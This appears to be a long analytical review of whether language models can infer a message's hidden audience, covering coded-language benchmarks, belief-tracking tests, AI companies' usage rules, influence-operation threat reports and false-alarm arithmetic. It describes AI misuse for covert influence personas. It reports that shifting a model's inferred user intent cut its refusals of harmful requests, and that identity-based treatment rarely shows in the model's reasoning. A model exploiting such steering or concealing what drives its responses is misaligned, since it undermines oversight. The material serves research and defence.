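In the trials of tailored messages, a guess about the reader had to be right anywhere from 4 to 88 percent of the time to be worth making. It is hard to say how often a model would correctly guess a hidden audience, because researchers have mostly tested three narrower abilities. A model may need to decode in-group language, such as a nickname for the landlord that only the residents use. It needs to keep track of what different readers know, for example that the landlord has seen the earlier emails and the neighbours haven't. It also needs to infer what the user is trying to achieve. A model that is good at one of these may not be good at the others, so it could recognise dog whistles and still write the tenant's letter only for the landlord.

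### Decoding in-group language

In an early test, described in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of about 300 dog whistles and asked a language model what each one covertly meant. Its answers improved when the prompt also explained what a dog whistle is, as de Kock, Talat and colleagues recount in *IYKYK* (2025). Mendelsohn's team also checked whether the model could spot dog whistles in real sentences, but they tried only five and called for a larger study.

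The *IYKYK* researchers ran a larger one on the language of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. They gave seven models 3,050 words from each forum and asked whether each word was in-group language. The best model, Llama 3.3, scored 80.0 out of 100 on Incels and 64.4 on Stormfront. This score, called F1, combines precision, the share of flagged items that the model was right to flag, with recall, the share of real cases that it found:

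F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Incels score is higher partly because of spelling. Members of that forum build new words from a few recurring pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score was 71.0.

Context helped more with defining words than with spotting them. Given only a term and an explanation of in-group language, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7 percent of the Incels terms. With full instructions and ten posts containing the term, it correctly defined 90.3 percent of the Incels terms and 73.5 percent of the Stormfront terms. Example posts can also mislead a model. Incels members use "apache" for a transphobic joke, but all ten posts in the prompt happened to be about helicopters. In the spotting task, example posts raised recall for most models and lowered precision. De Kock and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompt said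 where the posts came from. If so, telling a model that posts come from extremists leads it to label more terms as in-group language, including some that aren't.

Later tests used less alarming material and newer models. Wan and colleagues asked five models which Chinese reviews on Google Maps contained coded language. Firoozfar and colleagues asked three other models to mark the coded expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, both with and without giving them a list of 11 ways to hide a meaning. One poster put a left-pointing arrow beside "deew" so that readers would read it backwards as "weed".

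| Test | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese reviews | Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 43% |
| Chinese reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% |
| Chinese reviews | GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% |
| Chinese reviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 92% |
| Chinese reviews | Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 68% |
| TikTok and Bluesky expressions | GPT-5.4 | 79% | 48% |
| TikTok and Bluesky expressions | GPT-5.4 with the list | 71% | 62% |
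| TikTok and Bluesky expressions | Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 62% |
| TikTok and Bluesky expressions | Sonnet 4.6 with the list | 72% | 66% |
| TikTok and Bluesky expressions | DeepSeek V4 | 68% | 53% |
| TikTok and Bluesky expressions | DeepSeek V4 with the list | 71% | 59% |

Most of these results show a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 8 percent of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged were ordinary. Qwen2.5-7B missed more than half of the coded reviews, and a fifth of the reviews it flagged were ordinary. With the list of hiding methods, GPT-5.4 found more codes but also raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek V4 improved on both counts. Firoozfar and colleagues think their list suits a first screening that people then check. They warn against using it to moderate posts automatically, where that check is missing, as it also is when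 an assistant acts on its suspicion during a conversation.

Skill at decoding one language doesn't transfer reliably to another. In 800 of the Chinese reviews, GPT-5.4 found only 12 percent of the coded expressions without the list and 36 percent with it. Sonnet 4.6 found 62 percent with the list.

Coded language also complicates tests of toxicity detection. In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,388 comments from a French forum, half of them toxic. GPT-4o flagged 99 percent of the toxic comments but also 30 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini did best of the models compared, classifying 87 percent of the comments correctly.

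GPT-4o-mini misread the comment "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes" as a comparison of prices. In some French online circles, "Swedes" is a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. The model had correctly identified "Aldophite Laire" as Adolf Hitler, but a reader can work that out from the sound, while nothing in the other comment indicates that "Swedes" doesn't mean Swedish people. This single example doesn't show how often the model makes such mistakes. Delaval and colleagues add that a person who didn't know the code would probably have made the same one.

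### Why real requests are harder

These scores probably overstate how well the same models would do with real users. They measure agreement with annotators' judgments, because the researchers worked from the texts and didn't ask the writers what they had meant. For the two extremist forums, a single expert labelled each full list of words, judging whether someone who used the word in a neutral setting would seem more likely to belong to the group. These labels record the expert's impression of a typical user of the word.

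Annotators also disagree. In the French study, a second annotator rated 16 percent of the comments the first had called harmless as toxic or possibly toxic. The two annotators of the Chinese reviews agreed almost perfectly on which ones were coded, but they could still both be wrong about what the writers meant.

A correct label may reveal little about the audience. The most common code in Wan and colleagues' reviews, appearing 102 times, is a character meaning "drip" that people write in place of a similar-sounding grammatical particle because it looks cute. A model that flags it is scored as correct, although the reviewer was probably not hiding anything from the restaurant.

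Codes also change, and people tend to drop one when moderators learn it. Wan and colleagues' reviews stop in 2022, and the researchers found most of the coded reviews by searching for expressions in a dictionary that they expanded as they went. They could easily have missed a code that was in no dictionary and resembled nothing in one. The test therefore favours a model that knows established codes, but an assistant will also encounter new ones.

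A single request rarely contains enough evidence. Llama 3.3 needed ten posts to define the Incels terms well, and one post helped only a little. The French comments were 5 to 25 words long, and the models saw them without the rest of the discussion. A user who asks an assistant to translate one line about teachers and Swedes provides no more context than this, and might be quoting someone from Stockholm.

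Researchers also need data with a much higher share of coded messages than an assistant would normally see, because otherwise they would have too few to study. About 45 percent of the TikTok and Bluesky posts contained coded language. So did 12 percent of Wan and colleagues' full set of Chinese reviews, compared with 0.35 percent of the ordinary restaurant reviews. Half of the French test comments were toxic, but fewer than 5 percent of the full collection were. When real cases are rarer, a larger share of the messages a model flags will be false alarms.

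Most of the models in these tests are older than those in use now, and newer models may recognize more codes. That would help with "Swedes", but not with a phrase that some people use as a code and others use innocently, if nothing in the request shows which use is meant.

### Keeping track of what each reader knows

A tenant who tells an assistant about a child's asthma may want the landlord to know about it but not the neighbours. The assistant then has to write for readers who know less than it does. Language models have a version of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one already knows.

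In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in short scenes. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The character shouldn't know, even though the model playing the character can read the Spanish.

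To separate leaks from lucky guesses, Zhang gave every scene a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. The score is the percentage of replies that mention their own scene's secret minus the percentage that mention the twin's. A model that guesses will mention both about equally often and score near zero, while a model that always leaks will score 100.

Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored an average of 67 when the character couldn't understand the language and 72 when the character couldn't hear the speech. Most of them answered correctly when Zhang asked directly whether the character could hear and understand. Yet they still wrote replies that ignored this limit, sometimes after stating it in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

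The leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored 1 or less in all the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 5.4. These models also nearly always passed on information that the character was allowed to have, so their low scores didn't come from withholding everything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the scene simply listed the languages the character knew, and 3 when the model had more time to reason.

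Small changes in presentation could undo this success. When Zhang rearranged the instructions, character descriptions and scene layout, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, though the other four commercial models stayed at 1 or below. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, went from 0 to 62 when only the layout changed. People write to assistants in many formats, so a good result in one is weak evidence of how a model will do in others.

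The most reliable remedy was to remove anything the character couldn't perceive from the model's input, which brought the average score of the open-weight models down to zero. This works only if somebody already knows what each person can perceive. Zhang also tried having the model list what the character could perceive before answering, which cut leaks by 65 percent on average but failed when the list itself contained the secret. An assistant could make a similar list of what the neighbours know before drafting the tenant's letter, but it would have to know that the neighbours were going to read the letter. Zhang's test is also similar to that task but not the same, because pretending to be an ignorant person is different from writing to one.

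Some audience problems also require a model to work out what one person thinks another person believes. Suppose the landlord and Priya both watch the tenant hang the boiler-room key on a hook. Priya leaves, and the landlord then sees the tenant move the key to a drawer. The landlord thinks the key is in the drawer and that Priya believes it is on the hook. To get both beliefs right, a model has to use both the hanging and the move. If Priya had stayed, the move alone would be enough to infer both, and a model could answer a question about Priya's belief just by saying where the key is.

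You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, use this difference to measure how much reasoning a question really requires. They take the chain of people in the question and build it up one person at a time, first the landlord, then what the landlord thinks Priya believes. At each step they find the latest event that settles the belief. The depth of the question, *r*, is the number of different events they end up with:

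*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *sₖ*}| ≤ *k*

Here *k* is the number of people in the chain and *s*₁ to *sₖ* are the events that settle each step. *r* is 2 in the version where Priya leaves and 1 in the version where she stays. When You and colleagues applied this measure to the deepest questions in three older tests, only 36.2, 6.6 and 2.5 percent of those questions required a separate event for every person named. A model could therefore have done well on those tests with much simpler reasoning than the questions appeared to need.

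You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which every step depends on a different event. The table shows how often models answered correctly without special prompting.

| Model | What one person believes | What one person thinks another believes | A chain of four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
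| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

People also found the questions hard, though they were tested in a small pilot and couldn't reread the stories. The models did better when they first wrote down who had witnessed each event and an ordinary program then looked up the answer. On the written stories, this raised the four models' average from about 55 percent with step-by-step prompting to 76.6 percent.

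The tenant's letter shouldn't need chains of four. Working out whether the neighbours know about the unanswered emails involves one group's knowledge, and working out whether the landlord realises that the neighbours have been following the dispute involves two parties. Most letters will be simpler than these stories, which the researchers designed to rule out shortcuts. But a model that gets 62 percent of two-person questions right could easily misjudge what the landlord thinks the neighbours know, especially after a long exchange in which people saw different messages.

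### Guessing what the user wants

Guessing the true audience partly means guessing the user's purpose. A model forms something like a picture of the user from the conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted and edited that picture using two copies of the same model.

1. The researchers show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent is good-faith or abusive. They record how likely the model thinks each answer is.
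2. One copy reads the conversation with no questions attached. The researchers take its internal state at the end, a long list of numbers *h*, and compress it into a list of only 128 numbers, *v* = *Ah*.
3. The other copy never sees the conversation. It gets only a question about the user, and the researchers add the compressed list to its own internal state *g*, which becomes *g* + *Bv*.
4. They adjust *A* and *B*, the two sets of weights that do the compressing and adding, until the second copy's answers are as close as possible to the ones they recorded at the start.

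All of the second copy's information about this particular user comes through those 128 numbers. The researchers can therefore read the model's inferences about the user from the numbers, and change those inferences by changing the numbers.

Researchers tested how a model's inferences about the user affect refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, using a standard set of harmful requests. The model normally refused 98 percent of them. When the researchers shifted the user's inferred intent from adversarial towards benign, without changing the requests, it refused 62 percent. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, and changing the user's inferred gender had about as little effect as the random changes.

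The motive this model infers therefore helps determine what it does, but the experiment doesn't test whether the inference is correct. The method is trained to reproduce the model's own answers about users, which aren't checked against facts about real people. Holmov and colleagues warn that those answers may be inaccurate or stereotyped. In the refusal test, the researchers supplied the new intent themselves, and the requests were as harmful as before.

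The researchers also found that, in all three small models they examined, the internal change from adversarial to benign intent was almost the same as the change from a hostile to a conversational manner, or from being sceptical of AI to trusting it. If a model relies on that shared signal, it may wrongly classify a user who is merely curt, or who doubts the assistant's advice, as having bad intentions. The refusal experiment used only harmful requests, so it can't show how often this happens when a rude user makes a harmless request.

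Larger models also react to who seems to be asking. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues sent Claude models the same borderline requests under 280 user identities, using details such as an email address and a note of the person's job. One request was for help creating a convincing hoax "for educational purposes". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than average when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. It treated them as suspicious 14 points more often than average when they seemed to come from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI.

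The difference may be reasonable, because a person's job can be evidence of why they are asking. Such large shifts were also unusual, and well-known people in AI got outright refusals about as often as anyone else. But in the main experiments, the model's reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1 percent of trials, so checking that reasoning would seldom reveal that the user's identity had affected the response.

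None of these studies measures whether a model can identify a true audience. Holmov and colleagues asked about 13 attributes of the user, and none concerns who will read the result. A search found no test that gives models a request and scores their guesses about whose reaction the user wants, though one may exist. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) comes fairly close. It tests whether a model can write separate instructions for several roles in a team of AI agents and include what each role needs. It also reviews earlier tests of belief tracking, choice of action and dialogue within an interaction. Zhang's scenes and You and colleagues' stories also specify who is involved, whereas a tenant who asks for a firm letter to the landlord may never mention the neighbours.

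## What do companies' rules say about a user's purpose and audience?

The company that trains an assistant partly decides how much it should infer from a request, such as when a tenant asks for a firm letter and never mentions the neighbours. OpenAI has published more on this than most companies. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its usage policies list what customers may not do with them.

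### What people want and what they have decided

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that as models become more capable, they need to do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive.

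Taken alone, that could encourage an assistant to look for an unstated audience behind every letter. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of the person's. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this, but it should leave the choice to the user, even if it expects them to regret it.

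The tenant's assistant could apply this directly. It may guess that the neighbours will read the letter, and it may mention that the tenant could copy them in. But if it adds the copy line unasked, or softens the letter because it has concluded that the tenant wants to humiliate the landlord, it has acted on a decision the tenant never made. The word "privately" matters because a tenant who hears the guess can reject it.

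A new subsection of the Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use conversations and memories to understand a user. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. If the tenant said last week that they were organising the building, the assistant has some evidence that the neighbours matter as an audience. It still shouldn't mention the child's asthma to the neighbours or treat the tenant's next letter to the gas company as part of a campaign.

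OpenAI is stricter about guesses that would change the viewpoint of an answer. Users can ask the model to take a side, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Similarly, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that context alone can change the model's default tone or style, but only an explicit instruction can change its default objectivity. So an assistant that has helped a tenant with five letters against a landlord may keep a friendly, informal tone, but it should still answer objectively if the tenant asks what a proposed rent law would do.

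Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version from October, includes one good example of an audience that the user doesn't mention. Someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI prefers a reply that would let a child keep believing and counts a flat "no" as a violation, partly because the user may be a parent with a child listening. A wrong guess does little harm, since an adult who is alone gets a slightly coy answer to a question they could probably answer themselves.

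The October 2025 version also gives general advice for unclear requests. The assistant should give an answer that works under several readings, or make a safe guess, and should state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should assume good intentions and never ask users to clarify their intent to decide whether to refuse. The assistant may therefore ask "Will anyone besides the landlord read this?" to improve the letter, but not to screen the tenant.

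### Messages aimed at one kind of voter

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec bars the assistant from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Neither users nor developers can override this rule. Examples of prohibited content include a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, and posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults by playing on their economic anxieties. A persuasive speech for any candidate is acceptable if it is for a broad audience.

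One of OpenAI's examples involves a user who may be lying about the audience. A 41-year-old man with two young daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring its persuasion to him. If it did tailor the arguments, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The assistant doesn't have to work out whether the user is telling the truth, because it gives the same answer either way.

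The rule is easy to avoid in other ways. Someone who wants to influence young voters can ask for a general speech about the cost of housing and then send it only to people under 25. The leaflet that promises to "get tough on inner-city crime" is addressed to every resident, so the rule wouldn't apply unless the candidate revealed whom the phrase was for. In effect, the rule gives the assistant a reason to refuse only when users disclose their audience.

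The rule may also block honest requests. In another example, a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In OpenAI's sample refusal, the assistant objects to messaging that targets a specific person "or" exploits their insecurities. If targeting a specific person is enough for a refusal, the assistant could also refuse to help a woman explain to her brother why she supports a school tax. But the rule itself is about manipulation, which suggests the assistant should help her.

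OpenAI describes the restriction as a cautious response to models' growing ability to persuade. The experiments on tailored messages suggest that an average user loses little by getting a general argument instead, and that the restriction prevents less harm than one might expect, at least for tailoring to age or political party.

### Why translation gets more freedom

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec lets the assistant translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, format or correct material the user supplies, even if the assistant would normally not be allowed to write the result from scratch. For example, the assistant should translate "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" into German.

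This exception covers most of the content the Spec classes as restricted or sensitive, but never sexual content involving minors. The Spec lists its rule on political manipulation under restricted content, so on a plain reading, an assistant that must refuse to write the letter to 32-year-old Black men may translate a finished one into Spanish.

The exception doesn't allow the assistant to add disallowed material, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for something harmful. Other rules still apply, including one against helping users who reveal an illicit purpose. For example, a tenant who wants to threaten the landlord with an invented criminal accusation can't get help by writing the threat in English and asking for a Polish translation.

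OpenAI gives several reasons for the leniency. Reworking text that a user already has adds little danger, and many simpler tools can translate or check spelling. People also have good reasons to process unpleasant material, such as moderating it.

The point about access works well for a drug recipe, where the danger lies in what the user learns, but less well for a message whose harm depends on who receives it. A person who has written a false rumour in English already knows what it says, but people who read only Persian can't be misled by it until someone translates it. The availability of other translation tools is a better argument, because refusing would often just send the user to another website.

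Both rules probably survived the 2026 rewrite. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with its "red-line principles" unchanged. In those principles, OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for targeted or scaled manipulation. The guidance OpenAI says it has mostly retired is about style. But the exceptions may still have changed, and a small change in the wording about transformation could matter a great deal to someone who wants a translation.

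### What customers may not do

The Spec leaves some kinds of misuse to the usage policies. OpenAI explains that spam and scams are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people use a text after the model writes it. It also acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent or how they will use the output. The company can restrict or close accounts later, when it has more evidence.

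OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit deceit, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning narrowly, as generating or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign can use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write different messages for different groups of voters, even if a human checks each one, or to decide which voter receives which message. The restrictions apply to every user, including people with no connection to a campaign.

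Translation is hard to classify under this scheme. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists translation among the tasks that campaigns may carry out, but the company's page on campaigning prohibits a workflow that "creates or adapts" scaled messages. A council candidate who has a speech translated for a meeting at a Polish community centre is clearly within the rules. If the candidate has a leaflet translated for every Polish-speaking household in the city, the assistant does the same work, but the result is a campaign message for one segment of voters. An assistant that sees only three paragraphs and the words "into Polish" can't tell which of these it is helping with.

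Anthropic allows more campaign work. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, the company replaced a blanket ban on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. The changes took effect on 15 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request. It describes influence operations as organised attempts to sway the public or change political results with invented people, made-up content or tricks that make a message look more popular than it is.

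Google last changed its main rules, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, in December 2024. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, they cover impersonation without disclosure, misleading claims of expertise and misrepresenting where content came from. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models it released in 2025, prohibits impersonating someone without permission, creating false online engagement such as fake reviews, and presenting the models' output as human-made. Meta has less power to enforce its rules because people can download Llama and run it on their own computers, where Meta can't see their requests.

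| Rule | What mainly decides whether it applies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: no targeted political manipulation | The audience, and the purpose of manipulating it |
| OpenAI: exception for transforming text | The text, which the user must supply |
| OpenAI: no political campaigning | The purpose and the scale, and sometimes the audience |
| OpenAI: no fake comments or endorsements | Concealment of the source |
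| Anthropic: influence operations | The purpose, and concealment of the source |
| Google: impersonation and false provenance | Concealment of the source |
| Meta: impersonation and false engagement | Concealment of the source |

Most of these rules concern people who hide where a message comes from, and none prohibits hiding whom it is for. A tenant who writes to a landlord while planning to show the letter to a tribunal doesn't break any rule in the table, and neither does a restaurant owner who answers one reviewer to impress future customers. In Goffman's terms, the companies mostly want readers to know the real principal, the person whose position the words express. An assistant can therefore be unsure who will read a text without having any reason to think the user is breaking a rule.

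The rules about provenance raise the question of whether the tenant misleads the landlord by signing a letter that an assistant wrote, since the landlord may assume that the tenant chose every word. Signing a letter normally commits a person to what it says, not to having drafted it, which is why people can sign letters written by lawyers and secretaries. A fake review is different because its value depends on the reader believing that a real customer ate the meal.

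### Judging the answer instead of the user

In August 2025 OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Yuan and colleagues explain the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). OpenAI had previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending largely on the user's intent. This worked for openly malicious requests but not for ones whose purpose was unclear, such as a question about laboratory technique that a student or a poisoner might ask.

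With "safe completions", training concentrates on whether the answer is safe. The model earns a reward that combines two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer must score well on both to get a high reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed answer to the laboratory question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Over many such examples, the model learns to give as much safe help as it can, regardless of who seems to be asking.

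Yuan and colleagues used the method in GPT-5 and compared it with earlier training, in both production models and controlled experiments. Models trained this way gave safer answers, especially to requests with both good and bad uses. Their remaining mistakes were less severe, and they were considerably more helpful.

A model that looks mainly at its own answer should depend less on guesses about motive, which strongly affected a small model's refusals in experiments by Holmov and colleagues. It should also be less likely to treat users worse for being curt.

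The method is less useful for persuasive text. A resident might fairly complain about a planning proposal by posting, "I've lived on this street for thirty years and nobody asked us." The same comment is fraudulent if a developer's rival pays someone in another country to post it under forty names, but a judge given only the output has no basis for scoring the two cases differently.

Leaving out detail doesn't help much either, because a comment from a fake resident can be vague and still be usable, while a vague description of a dangerous experiment may be useless to a poisoner. Yuan and colleagues emphasise fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the danger increases with the amount of practical detail. In persuasion, the danger often depends on who appears to be speaking, how many copies there are and who receives them, and the assistant may not learn any of this from the request.

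### How operations came to light

AI companies' threat reports describe what investigators found when they looked beyond single requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes an operation that the company called Sneer Review, run from ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators used the accounts to write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu for TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. Some comments praised the closure of the US government's aid agency and others condemned it. Another set attacked a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party. The operators then had ChatGPT write an article claiming that the game had provoked a widespread backlash.

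The comments seemed to address the game's makers or other commenters, but they were meant to make onlookers think that many people disliked the game. A single request for a rude comment about a game would not have revealed this. The pattern became visible because the same operation often wrote both a post and the replies to it. Its operators also asked ChatGPT to help write detailed performance reviews of their work, and the activity described in them matched what investigators saw on social media.

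The operations in that report seem to have had little reach. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told NPR in June 2025 that using AI had generally not brought them more engagement. But OpenAI had disrupted most of them early, so this doesn't show how far they would have spread otherwise.

Translated or foreign-language writing can look even more ordinary. An earlier OpenAI report, from February 2025, describes Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to produce long Spanish articles criticising the United States. News outlets in Latin America published some of them, in several cases as sponsored content. A journalist, a student or an opposition politician could have made the same request. Investigators learned more from where the articles appeared and from the fact that the same operation was writing English comments attacking a Chinese dissident. The articles had a potentially large audience because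 they ran in established outlets, but that doesn't show how many people read them or what they thought.

Anthropic found that a commercial service had used its model, Claude, to run over 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several political clients (*Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*, 2025). The operator kept structured records of each persona's views and history. Claude wrote comments in each persona's voice and language, and also decided whether the persona should like, share, answer or ignore a given post.

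Here, a single request could have looked suspicious because few people need help deciding what an invented voter should "like", although a novelist or a researcher simulating a social network might ask something similar. The number of personas, the records linking them and their activity on real platforms made these innocent explanations much less likely. Anthropic reports that the personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts and that none of their posts went viral. The number of accounts doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind.

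Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user who revealed the purpose of a request almost at once. The user, who was associated with Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents in China and abroad. These reports led OpenAI to infer a large, well-funded effort to suppress dissent.

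ChatGPT could refuse after a single request because the user stated the aim. But that request alone couldn't have revealed the wider operation, which became known through the reports. The refusal shows only that this user didn't get this plan from ChatGPT. The user could have written it without help or used another model.

Evidence from several requests can add up quickly, at least in theory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one account in 10,000 belongs to an influence operation, and that such accounts are twice as likely as others to ask for a certain kind of angry comment. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to an operation only to about 2 in 10,000. If ten requests each doubled the odds, they would multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance would rise to about 9 percent:

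1,024 ÷ (1,024 + 9,999) ≈ 0.09

That calculation treats each request as independent evidence, so it overstates what the requests show together. Somebody who manages a football club's social media might ask for ten angry comments in one morning, and an investigator would learn very little from the ones after the first few. Volume alone is therefore a weak sign. An innocent reason is much harder to find when one account requests a complaint, comments from five strangers agreeing with it, and a news article about the public's anger.

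Companies look for these patterns outside the conversation. OpenAI has teams that investigate covert influence operations and other misuse. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many accounts were involved in influence operations.

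Investigators can also miss operations. An operator can spread requests over many accounts or several companies' models, so each company may see only a few ordinary comments. Threat reports describe only the operations that companies found. In some of these, the operation's staff carelessly asked a chatbot to write up their achievements, and more careful operators may leave fewer clues.

### How well models follow the rules

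Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

1. They divided each company's document into separate statements. OpenAI's produced 46.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 920 for OpenAI's rules.
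3. Each model answered the prompts.
4. Other models, or sometimes the same one, judged whether each answer followed the statement.

The researchers focused especially on whether each company's model followed that company's rules when assessed by the company's own judge, which they considered a minimum standard. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules in 79 percent of cases on average, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgmental refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's rules, but the companies' scores aren't directly comparable because their rules and test prompts differed.

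GPT-4.1 scored low on political manipulation, but it may have broken the rule less often for real users than in the test. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so the test contained more difficult cases than ordinary use would. The judges could also be too literal. On a rule about preventing imminent harm, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule called for disclaimers and generic advice. They might have made similar mistakes about political messages, where it is harder to tell persuasion from manipulation. The models tested are also now well out of date.

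Anthropic more recently tested how well its models follow its election rules, using 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In a separate test, simulated users tried to build an influence operation step by step over a conversation. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. The whole conversation was available to the model in this test, but a real operator could open a new chat for each comment, which would make the pattern harder to detect.

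In March 2026, OpenAI released its own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. It reports that newer models do better than older ones, though a small part of the difference exists because it judged the older models by more recent rules.

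## How often would an assistant suspect the wrong people?

Most people who ask an assistant for an angry comment about a planning proposal are angry about it themselves, but a few may be working for a concealed campaign. The base rate is the share of all these requesters who work for such a campaign. When it is low, most of the people that even a good detector flags will be innocent.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests serve a concealed campaign, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 campaign requests and 4,995 ordinary ones, so only 1.8 percent of its 5,085 flags would be correct. These numbers are illustrative, because companies can count only the campaigns they find. The table shows how the results change with different numbers.

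| Campaign requests per 100,000 | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 5,850 | 15% |
| 100 | 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 1,089 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 190 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 109 | 8% |

Catching more campaigns barely helps. If the detector caught all 100 instead of 90, still only 2 percent of its flags would be right. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For nine flags in ten to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only one ordinary request in 10,000.

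A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is realistic for this kind of task. Judging by its scores in the test on Chinese restaurant reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the ordinary reviews. Coded language is far rarer in typical restaurant reviews, so only about one in 20 of the reviews it flagged there would actually contain any.

In the original example, a flag still raises the chance that a request comes from a campaign from 0.1 to 1.8 percent, which could justify looking at what else the account has done. But an assistant that sees only a single message has no other evidence to check. If it refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 55 innocent people for each campaign request it stopped.

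The errors would also affect some people more than others. A detector reacts to features of a person's writing, such as bluntness or an unusual phrase, and those features tend to recur, so it could flag some innocent people every week and never flag others.

### Where a suspicious habit might come from

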